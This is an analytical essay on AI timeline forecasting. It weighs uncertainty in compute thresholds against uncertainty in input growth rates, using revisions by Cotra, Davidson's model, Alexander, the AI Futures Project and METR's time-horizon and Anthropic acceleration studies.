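After the same failure to reach AGI, Davidson's forecaster can conclude that AGI is further away, while someone with Barnett's distribution can conclude that it is closer. For Davidson's forecaster, with one virtual success, each failed trial adds one trial to the median number still to come. A trial is a 1% increase, and an order of magnitude contains about 231 of them, so each order of magnitude that passes without AGI adds another to the median distance remaining. In the table based on Barnett's distribution, going from 10²⁹ to 10³¹ FLOP without success reduces the remaining distance from 3.6 orders of magnitude to 2.4.

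Davidson's approach deliberately leaves out how capable existing AI is, though he acknowledged that some people consider this the most important evidence. He thought the omission made the approach's near-term probabilities of AGI too high, because the systems of 2021 were still far from AGI.

### How much each uncertainty adds to the date

If input data hardly change the threshold, they can still narrow the forecast by pinning down the growth rate. How much they narrow it depends on how much of the uncertainty in the date comes from growth. If d is the distance to the threshold in orders of magnitude, the wait is d ÷ g. For fairly small, independent errors, its standard deviation is roughly

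√[(σ_d ÷ g)² + (d × σ_g ÷ g²)²]

where σ_d and σ_g are the standard deviations of the distance and the growth rate.

Suppose the threshold is 6 ± 3 orders of magnitude away and growth is 1.03 ± 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, where the ranges are standard deviations. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports the central growth rate, which is 10.7-fold a year. The threshold then contributes about 2.9 years of uncertainty and the growth rate about 0.85. These add as squares, so the total is about 3.0 years.

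Knowing the growth rate exactly would reduce the total standard deviation only from 3.0 years to 2.9, while knowing the threshold exactly would reduce it to 0.85. The threshold accounts for more than nine-tenths of the variance (the square of the standard deviation).

These results reflect the proportional uncertainties, which are 50% for the distance and about 15% for the growth rate. If the growth rate were also uncertain by 50%, or about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, the two would contribute about equally to a total uncertainty of about 4 years. Learning the growth rate would then be much more useful, since it would reduce the total to 2.9 years.

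The ±0.15 range is conservative for physical training compute, since Epoch AI's 90% interval is less than 0.2 orders of magnitude wide. It may be too narrow for algorithms. The estimates of 1.6-fold and 3-fold a year are about 0.27 orders of magnitude apart, and MIRI's upper estimate of 60-fold is 1.3 orders of magnitude above the 3-fold estimate. These estimates measure different things, though, so the full spread between them shouldn't count as uncertainty about one growth rate. Growth errors can also dominate in practice, as they did in the largest revisions to Cotra's forecast.

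The input trends may also depend on one another. Researchers had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested some of the main innovations separately at small scale and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that innovations they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold. Their experiments at different scales explained much of the remaining gap, which suggests that some algorithms save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

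In that case, a slowdown in training compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and the combined growth rate would be more uncertain than if the two were independent. But raising the standard deviation of the combined rate from 0.15 to 0.20 increases the uncertainty in the date only from about 3.0 to 3.1 years. A link between the two inputs also gives no information about the threshold, because the derivation only requires their combined growth to be independent of the threshold.

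### When inputs and threshold are linked

The threshold may affect input growth through investment. If the threshold is low, today's AI might be more capable, and capable AI attracts money. According to Epoch AI, computing power from newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) attributes the boom to language models quickly gaining hundreds of millions of users and billions of dollars in revenue. Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023.

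Individual companies show the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of almost $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026.

Davidson expected investment to follow capability, and thought a $100 billion training run would be plausible only if earlier spending had produced promising and profitable results. Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* described a possible feedback loop in which profitable AI attracts investment, investment speeds up improvements in algorithms and compute, and these make more profitable AI possible.

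To see how much we could learn about the threshold from investment, suppose impressive AI products are 60% likely by now if the threshold is near and 30% likely if it is far. Seeing such products gives a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of a near threshold. Suppose also that an investment boom follows impressive products 80% of the time and happens without them 20% of the time. A boom is then 56% likely if the threshold is near and 38% likely if it is far, so someone who saw only the boom would get a ratio of about 1.5. If booms happened without impressive products half the time, perhaps because investors followed fashion, the ratio would fall to about 1.15.

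In this example, the boom depends only on the products, so treating both as evidence about the threshold would count the same evidence twice. Investment could add evidence if investors know about unreleased models, but outsiders would have to separate that knowledge from ordinary optimism. A slowdown is also hard to interpret, because it may only mean that manufacturers can't make chips fast enough.

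Spending could later become more informative about the threshold. Epoch AI expects Anthropic and OpenAI to take a larger share of the world's AI compute over the next few years, after which continued scaling would require an economic transformation. If training compute kept growing at its current rate well beyond that point, AI would probably be having a very large economic effect, but forecasters could then observe that effect directly.

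Automated research links inputs to the threshold more directly. In Davidson's 2023 model, for example, input growth depends partly on how close the threshold is. Epoch AI found that, with the model's default settings, full automation arrives around 2040, or in 2053 if the effects of partial automation are switched off. In such a model, the data on inputs depend on the threshold even for a fixed starting growth rate, so the likelihood is no longer flat.

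An acceleration in input growth would suggest that the threshold is close enough for AI to be doing a noticeable share of the research. It wouldn't help distinguish between more distant thresholds, since they would all imply roughly the same growth today.

Detecting the acceleration requires measuring algorithmic progress precisely enough. Suppose that if the threshold were near, progress would by now have sped up from 0.50 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, and researchers measure 0.65. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.15, the likelihood ratio in favour of a near threshold is about 1.65. If the standard deviation is 0.30, which is closer to the difference between the 1.6-fold and 3-fold estimates, the ratio is only about 1.13.

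Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which collaborators on OpenAI's Codex codebase merged code that took very high effort rose from about 2% to 8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. This suggests that AI is speeding up coding at OpenAI, but faster coding may not make algorithms improve faster. In a report listed on the same page, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers could be limited by how well they can divide their work and combine the results. If so, steady algorithmic progress would be only weak evidence against a near threshold.

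Fast growth and a low threshold could also have a common cause. If good learning algorithms are easy to find, researchers will improve them quickly, and transformative AI may need relatively little compute. Suppose a forecaster gives the growth rate and the threshold a correlation of −0.3, then learns that effective compute is growing by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, one standard deviation above the expected 1.03. The forecaster's mean estimate of the threshold falls by 0.3 × 3, or 0.9 orders of magnitude. The standard deviation of the threshold falls only from 3 to about 2.9.

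If the threshold is six orders of magnitude away, the faster growth alone would cut the wait from 5.8 years to 5.1, and the lower threshold would cut it further, to 4.3. So even a modest correlation can affect the date as much as the growth rate does. But the −0.3 is only an assumption, and we can't test it with data on inputs alone, because they include no observation of the threshold to compare with growth.

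The fact that transformative AI has not arrived pushes the estimate in the opposite direction. If algorithms have improved faster than forecasters thought, effective compute has already passed more of the possible thresholds without producing transformative AI. In the Grok 4 calculation, replacing 1.6-fold yearly progress with 60-fold raised the median threshold by about 0.9 orders of magnitude. News of faster algorithmic progress could therefore raise or lower a forecaster's estimate of the threshold, depending on how strongly they think fast progress and a low threshold go together.

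## What moved the forecasts between 2020 and 2026

If the threshold was the larger uncertainty, we should see that in how forecasters later revised their dates. Between 2020 and 2026 they corrected their growth rates, changed their threshold estimates and rebuilt parts of their models. For several of these revisions, we can estimate how many years each change moved the forecast.

### Cotra's 2022 revision

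Two years after finishing her report, Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first two were about the threshold for transformative AI.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra imagined that a transformative model would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022, she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of machine-learning research, because that would soon lead to the rest. For example, if the field were ten years away from building an AI scientist, AI researchers that made it ten times faster would reduce that to one year. Her definition of transformative AI hadn't changed, but a smaller and more specialised model now seemed enough to bring it about.

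Cotra's second reason, which followed from the first, was that the earliest transformative models might not need training over long horizons. She had favoured long horizons because she thought a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, and she had seen little evidence since 2020 that this kind of training required less compute than before. But she now thought coding models could learn inefficiently from short examples, because there is so much code to train on, and still speed up AI research enormously.

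Cotra also gave more weight to scaling up language models. Her short-horizon anchor had ranged from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, with a mean of about 32, while a language model's horizon is about one second. Where a one-second horizon is enough, the compute requirement falls by about 1.5 orders of magnitude. Cotra said she had thought of this possibility in 2020 but had found it less salient.

The main correction to Cotra's input data was that she had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At 3.6-fold annual growth in effective compute, a tenfold head start saves a little under two years, and it saves more in the later decades of her forecast, when growth is slower. Cotra didn't change the rate at which she expected prices to fall. She did expect investment and partial automation to speed up research, an effect her 2020 model had left out.

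Some of her observations of AI systems changed her forecast only modestly. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, but she had already given an 80% chance that scaling up 2020 methods would work. Progress on several benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted, and she wasn't sure how much that should change her dates.

DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study pushed Cotra toward a longer forecast by showing that developers should train a model of a given size on more data than they had been using. She had fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain, so needing more data per parameter raised her compute requirement. This puzzled a commenter, who pointed out that developers could still use the old recipe if it took less compute. A forecaster who instead fixes the prediction error a model must reach, as in Epoch AI's Direct Approach, would lower the requirement, because the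 new recipe reaches that error with less compute.

Cotra calculated that going from 15% to 35% was equivalent to seeing evidence three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't:

(0.35 ÷ 0.65) ÷ (0.15 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 3.05

This ratio reflects both her observations and her further thinking, so we shouldn't read it as the strength of the evidence from two years of data alone.

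Another commenter questioned the lower bar because compute limits a lot of AI research, and replacing every human researcher wouldn't make large experiments run any faster. If so, automating machine-learning research might speed up the field much less than tenfold, and some of the reduction in Cotra's threshold would have to be reversed.

### New numbers in Davidson's model

In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model, which by default predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. He made two changes and tested each separately.

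Crox first replaced the growth rates. The default settings had physical training compute growing about 1.9-fold a year and effective compute about 2.5-fold. Epoch AI's data pointed to four- to fivefold growth in physical compute and threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency, or about 12-fold growth in effective compute. In Davidson's model, each doubling of research effort produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so Crox set research effort to grow 2.4-fold a year, which gives about threefold efficiency growth (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3).

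He then guessed that companies could use the systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. He put the effective compute of those systems at about 10²⁷ FLOP, using 2022 algorithms as the base. In Davidson's central estimate, going from 1% to 20% automation takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four. On a logarithmic scale, 2.5% is about 0.6 orders of magnitude of compute past 1%, which leaves 5.4 before full automation. That puts full automation at roughly 2 × 10³² FLOP, compared with Davidson's 10³⁶.

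| | Threshold of 10³⁶ FLOP | Threshold of 2 × 10³² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's default growth | 2040 | 2032 |
| Growth based on Epoch AI's data | late 2034 | late 2028 |

Faster growth alone brings the date forward by a little over five years, while the lower threshold alone brings it forward by eight. The threshold also matters more when the two changes are combined. Lowering it brings the date forward another six years if the new growth rates are already in place, whereas faster growth adds only a little over three if the threshold has already been lowered.

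The change in the automation share moved the date more than the change in growth, but the evidence for it was much weaker. Epoch AI had estimated growth from hundreds of training runs. For the automation share, Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable and admitted that it was hard to ground in data. He cited tests in which models did research and engineering tasks about as well as a good researcher working for 30 minutes, and others in which they matched researchers who had about four hours. But success on selected tasks doesn't show what share of all research tasks AI can do.

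Crox also built scenarios outside the interactive model. In the aggressive one, 2024 systems could already automate 10% of research tasks, the gap from 1% to 100% was 4.5 orders of magnitude, and growth didn't slow. AI then automated everything by the end of 2026. In the conservative one, 2024 systems could automate 1%, the gap was eight orders of magnitude, and growth slowed sharply, which delayed full automation until about 2036.

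### The case that growth was the mistake

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten argues instead that Cotra's method was sound and that her forecast failed mainly because she misjudged algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the later estimate was 200%.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her chief source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no model can yet do. Alexander argues that the AlexNet result instead understated progress, because matching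 AlexNet was an easy task with few improvements left to find, while frontier work had many.

Most of Cotra's error came from relying on image recognition rather than from the adjustment. Halving the compute needed every 16 months is an efficiency gain of about 68% a year, so her estimate would have been far below 200% even without the adjustment.

Alexander also argues that the choice of anchor hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out and keeping only the middle one barely changes the result. He adds that AI had to cross about twelve orders of magnitude after GPT-3, so differences between the anchors matter little compared with an error in the growth rate.

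We can check this by assuming constant growth. The table starts from Alexander's round figure of 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 and applies the expected and actual growth rates he gives for effective compute.

| Threshold | Orders of magnitude above GPT-3 | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, 10³¹ FLOP | 8 | 14.4 | 7.8 |
| Alexander's distance, 10³⁵ FLOP | 12 | 21.6 | 11.7 |
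| Long horizon, 10³⁸ FLOP | 15 | 27.0 | 14.6 |

Correcting the growth rate shortens the wait for twelve orders of magnitude of growth by about ten years. To get the same reduction at the old rate, Cotra would have had to lower the threshold by about 5.5 orders of magnitude. This supports Alexander's claim that the growth error was large enough to spoil the forecast.

His claim about the anchors is true of Cotra's weighted average but not of the anchors taken separately. A short-horizon forecaster and a long-horizon one would disagree by 12.6 years at the old growth rate and would still disagree by 6.8 years at the new one. Faster growth nearly halves the gap, but it shortens both waits in the same proportion, so the long-horizon forecaster still expects to wait almost twice as long.

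As the threshold gets closer, errors about where it lies matter more relative to errors about growth. After six years of 10.7-fold annual growth, about 5.8 of the twelve orders of magnitude remain. Mistaking 10.7-fold growth for 3.6-fold would now add about five years to the forecast, half as much as in 2020. But placing the threshold three orders of magnitude too high still adds 2.9 years, the same as in 2020 at that growth rate.

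To support his argument, Alexander says Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. Crox's results don't support this use of the date. With Epoch AI's growth figures alone, he got late 2034, and he got dates around 2030 only when he also lowered the threshold by nearly four orders of magnitude. A similar problem may affect *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which attributes dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s to faster progress in compute and algorithms, without mentioning a lower threshold.

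Cotra's model also made the input trends look more certain than they were. Alexander quotes Hobbhahn's criticism that she used single values instead of distributions for how quickly hardware prices would fall and algorithms would improve. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median. A wide distribution for algorithmic progress would have given those dates more probability, even with the same anchors.

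### Reconciling the growth figures

Crox and Alexander give different rates both for what forecasters expected and for what happened. Crox's 2.5-fold rate comes from the default settings of Davidson's interactive model, while Alexander gives 3.6-fold for Cotra and Davidson together. If Alexander's figure includes 30% better algorithms, physical compute must be growing about 2.8-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold in Crox's account, so most of the difference is in physical compute.

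Crox and Alexander both calculate actual growth in effective compute by multiplying threefold algorithmic progress by growth in physical compute. Crox uses at least fourfold growth in physical compute and gets about 12-fold, while Alexander uses 3.6-fold and gets 10.7-fold after rounding. Alexander's post also gives 3.6-fold as the growth in effective compute that forecasters expected.

The estimates of 3.6 and at least 4 probably differ because of how they were calculated. Alexander multiplies growth in spending, hardware price-performance and training length, while Crox uses Epoch AI's estimate for training runs as a whole. Crox noticed that Epoch AI's separate figures, 2.6-fold growth in spending and 1.35-fold improvement in hardware, multiply to only 3.5-fold growth, less than the measured total of 4.6-fold.

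The measured growth in training compute has been fairly stable. In an analysis of models released up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, with a 90% interval of 3.7-fold to 4.6-fold. For models among the ten largest at release, it had grown 5.3-fold a year over the whole period, but about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. Training compute for language models grew even faster at first, then slowed to about fivefold a year around 2020, once the largest had caught up with the biggest models in other fields.

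Epoch AI tested these rates by starting from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. By GPT-4's release in March 2023, the largest training run would have reached 10²⁵ FLOP at fourfold annual growth and 3 × 10²⁵ at fivefold growth. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, after the analysis, and Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP also falls between the two projections for that date, about 3.5 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁷.

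Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year. Combined with threefold algorithmic progress, this makes effective compute grow 15-fold a year. At that rate, the twelve orders of magnitude from GPT-3 take 10.2 years, compared with 11.1 at Crox's rate and 11.7 at Alexander's. Disagreements about physical compute growth now change the total time by about a year and a half, and the remaining time by less.

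### When the model itself changed

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, has revised its forecasts in both directions. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, along with a model whose median settings put the arrival of a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028. Its December 2025 model gave 2032. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, changes to the modelling altered the developers' views more than new evidence did.

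The main change was a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. With less speedup in that period, progress accelerates later, which moved the forecast for full automation of coding back by about three to five years. Eli Lifland, one of the developers, then moved his own median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

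Three months later the forecasts moved back toward earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements, and recent models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

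If AI starts with an 80% horizon of one hour and a working year has 2,000 hours, reaching a three-year horizon takes about 12.5 doublings, or 69 months at the old pace. Of Kokotajlo's two changes, the faster doubling saves about 19 months, while lowering the requirement to one year removes about 1.6 doublings and saves about 9 months at the old pace. The real model also lets the pace change over time, but Lifland's revision also suggests that the faster pace mattered more. His median moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's, although the update lists no change to his required horizon.

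In this case the measured trend seems to have mattered more than the revised threshold. But unlike an input trend, a time-horizon trend depends on both how quickly effective compute is growing and how much each increase improves performance, so a faster trend could reflect a change in either. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which added other kinds of evidence, moved its dates only slightly earlier.

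### Faster progress at Anthropic

The most recent evidence on growth comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which evaluators spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

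METR based its estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

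METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. In a compute-based model, the extra speed would therefore have to come from algorithmic progress.

Suppose index scores rise steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, and that before the acceleration physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improved threefold. Together these add about 1.03 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. If growth in physical compute is unchanged, doubling that rate requires algorithms to improve about 32-fold a year, and making it 1.4 times as fast requires about eightfold. METR had seen Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress but couldn't publish them.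 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster.

In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggesting that Anthropic might simply have been late in adopting large-scale training for reasoning. The industry's best index scores had begun rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and OpenAI's own models accounted for that acceleration. Anthropic's scores made a similar jump in late 2025. On this account, each company had sped up once, and the frontier was not rising four times as fast as before.

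Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this explanation some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. But METR had access to staff and internal data that nostalgebraist did not. It is also possible that a late start on reasoning explains the first jump and AI assistance explains more of the progress since then.

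Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI made researchers more productive but argues that METR credited it with too much of the acceleration. More productive researchers have more ideas to test, which gives a company reason to buy more compute for experiments. He uses an equation in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by 0.55 gives AI a share of about 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half.

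The acceleration is evidence of a nearby threshold only to the extent that AI caused the acceleration. If it happened because Anthropic adopted reasoning training late or bought more compute for experiments, the threshold could still be far away.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the assessment moved many people towards shorter timelines. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Crox's aggressive scenario, with full automation by the end of 2026, was therefore too fast, though we can't tell from this whether he set the automation share too high, the gap too small or the growth rate too high.

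If progress stays at twice the earlier rate, crossing six orders of magnitude would take about three years instead of six, and a disagreement of three orders of magnitude would change the forecast by about a year and a half. If AI keeps making its own development faster, these times could be much shorter. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that in that case a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

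## Inferring the threshold from capability at a given level of compute

A benchmark score is evidence about the compute threshold only when forecasters know how much compute went into the model. With scores for several models at different levels of effective compute, they can fit a response curve, which relates effective compute to a measured capability. They then choose the score that would count as reaching the milestone and read off the compute at which the curve reaches that score.

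A 2025 forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, follows these steps in a simple way. It plots METR's time horizons at 50% success against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, both on logarithmic scales. On the fitted line, ten times the compute corresponds to a horizon about five times as long. The author guessed that a weak superintelligence could do tasks that take a person 100 years, a horizon the line reaches at about 10³⁵ FLOP.

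Each step of this estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI had no compute estimates for several leading models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, and the line fitted only moderately well. Using just the four GPT models improved the fit, but the horizon then grew only 3.2-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. The post puts a horizon of two and a half months at 10³¹ FLOP. Getting from there to 100 years, which was itself a guess, takes another 3.9 orders of magnitude of compute with the original slope and 5.3 with the GPT-only slope.

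The slope also reflects improvements in algorithms as well as increases in compute. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B took about as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 but had a much longer horizon. The author admitted that the data couldn't separate the two kinds of improvement, so 10³⁵ FLOP isn't the requirement for any particular year's algorithms. A commenter also objected to using total training compute as the horizontal axis. Models with heavy reinforcement learning, such as DeepSeek's R1, lay above a line through the older GPT models, so a single total leaves out something important.

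### How firm the measured horizons are

METR's suite has 228 software tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. METR usually gets about four timed attempts at each task from software engineers and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate. Each AI then attempts each task several times, and METR fits the curve

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

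where t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x). When t equals h the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

In March 2026 METR examined how much the results depended on choices like these. The leading model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
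|---|---|
| Standard | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | roughly 10 to 11 hours |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Correct for those errors and leave out public tasks | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The 9-hour result is odd because the altered data describe a strictly better model. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make its slope gentler and raise its predictions for long tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

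The correction for task lengths accounts for variation in how long humans take. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are therefore probably shorter than they appear. METR stressed that this correction is very uncertain. It considered the choice of tasks the largest source of error, often a factor of two in either direction.

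A factor of two is only one doubling, though. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year and horizons double every 131 days, each doubling takes about 0.37 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Halving every model's measured horizon would raise the estimated threshold by that amount and delay the milestone by about four months.

Errors in the trend matter more. In January 2026 METR replaced its task suite, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates used slightly different sets of models. Going from a one-hour horizon to a working year (2,000 hours) takes about 11 doublings, which require 5.1 orders of magnitude of effective compute at the old pace and 4.1 at the new one. Changing the tasks lowered the estimated threshold by a factor of ten without any change in the AI systems.

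The data also stop far short of the horizons of months or years that forecasters care about, so forecasters have to extrapolate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours, or about two working days, are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's report on METR's test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

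Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that even within this range, multiplying human time by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for AI. They reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the linear method did, on all 12 measures.

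Outside that flat stretch the relationship is close to linear, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for it to stay linear for longer tasks. Extending the straight line puts the threshold too high if a year-long project is hardly more difficult for an AI than a month-long one, and too low if long projects bring new kinds of difficulty.

### From a horizon to an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Model's developers convert METR's horizon trend from a trend over time into one over effective compute, by simulating how effective compute would have grown with human researchers alone. They then extend it to the horizon they have chosen for the Automated Coder. One of them explained in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that they use horizons only to set the compute threshold, and that they could have used a brain-based estimate instead.

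The developers prefer benchmarks to brain comparisons because a response curve changes as new results come in, while a brain comparison gives the same threshold however well current models perform. They acknowledge that brain comparisons have a surprisingly good record, since Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used them around 2000 to predict artificial general intelligence in the late 2020s. They also limit their trust in their own method, using the rule of thumb that a trend may continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's trend began in 2019, so in late 2025 this rule supported extrapolating it for about seven more years.

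Choosing the horizon is hard because nobody has defined what a very long one means. A commenter asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with as much feedback from a manager as a person gets, or would have to do it with less. He thought that both three years and 125 years were far more than an AI would need to automate most coding. Kokotajlo agreed about the 125 years. Someone else defended a very long horizon as a way to allow for the unwritten knowledge people build up on the job.

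### Whether doublings get easier

The developers also have to decide whether each doubling of the horizon takes as much effective compute as the last. Kokotajlo thinks doublings must eventually get easier. Under what he considers the natural definition of a horizon, an employer does better to use the AI for coding tasks much shorter than the horizon and to hire a person for much longer ones. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would therefore have an infinite horizon. An exponential trend never becomes infinite, so if such an AI will one day exist, the horizon must eventually grow superexponentially, with doublings getting easier.

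Suppose the next doubling takes d orders of magnitude of effective compute, and each later doubling takes r times as much as the one before. Then n doublings take

d × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

or simply n × d if r is 1. The table starts from a horizon of one hour and sets d at 0.4, close to the recent trend.

| Horizon reached | Orders of magnitude needed if r = 0.9 | If r = 1 | If r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
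| 8 hours | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| One working month | 2.2 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| One working year | 2.7 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| 100 working years | 3.4 | 7.0 | 17.4 |

For horizons up to 8 hours, the curves differ by about 0.1 orders of magnitude from one column to the next. An error of about a quarter in the measured horizon would have the same effect, and METR allows for a factor of two, so the same data can fit all three curves. At a horizon of 100 years, they differ by 14 orders of magnitude because the small difference between doublings compounds.

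The value of r also determines how much the choice of horizon matters. If r is 0.9, requiring a 100-year horizon instead of a one-month horizon adds 1.2 orders of magnitude, and even an infinite horizon takes only 4.0 in total. If r is 1, going from one month to 100 years adds 4.1.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, made this sensitivity his main objection to the model. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he noted that changing this one parameter could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. He suspected that time horizons are too poorly defined to estimate the parameter precisely, and built a simpler model that doesn't use them.

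The effect is smaller but still large in Kokotajlo's forecast. With his December 2025 settings, replacing superexponential growth with exponential growth moved the date from 2029 to 2034. Exponential growth with the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, gave 2030. He wasn't sure he should keep his other settings when assuming exponential growth, since it implies a different meaning of "horizon" and perhaps a different requirement for the Automated Coder.

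In 2025, Kokotajlo doubted that the faster trend since 2024 meant doublings were already getting easier. Scores on other benchmarks had also started rising faster, and he had no theoretical reason to expect superexponential growth there. Companies had also started spending much more on reinforcement learning in 2024 and couldn't keep increasing that spending at the same pace, so he expected a slowdown. The fast trend continued into 2026, but this doesn't establish the value of r, since a steady four-month doubling time is still exponential growth.

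His argument about infinity is also weaker for transformative AI than for coding. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that growth can keep speeding up without becoming infinite at a finite date, and warns that time horizons could become infinite while other measures of intelligence do not. An AI that beats people at coding tasks of any length would be an Automated Coder or close to it, but it could still be poor at much of the work that transformative AI would have to do.

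Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, instead fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's results for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. On this curve, growth stopped accelerating in June 2025. However, they compared the curves on the same data they had used to fit them, and conceded that data alone could not rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau.

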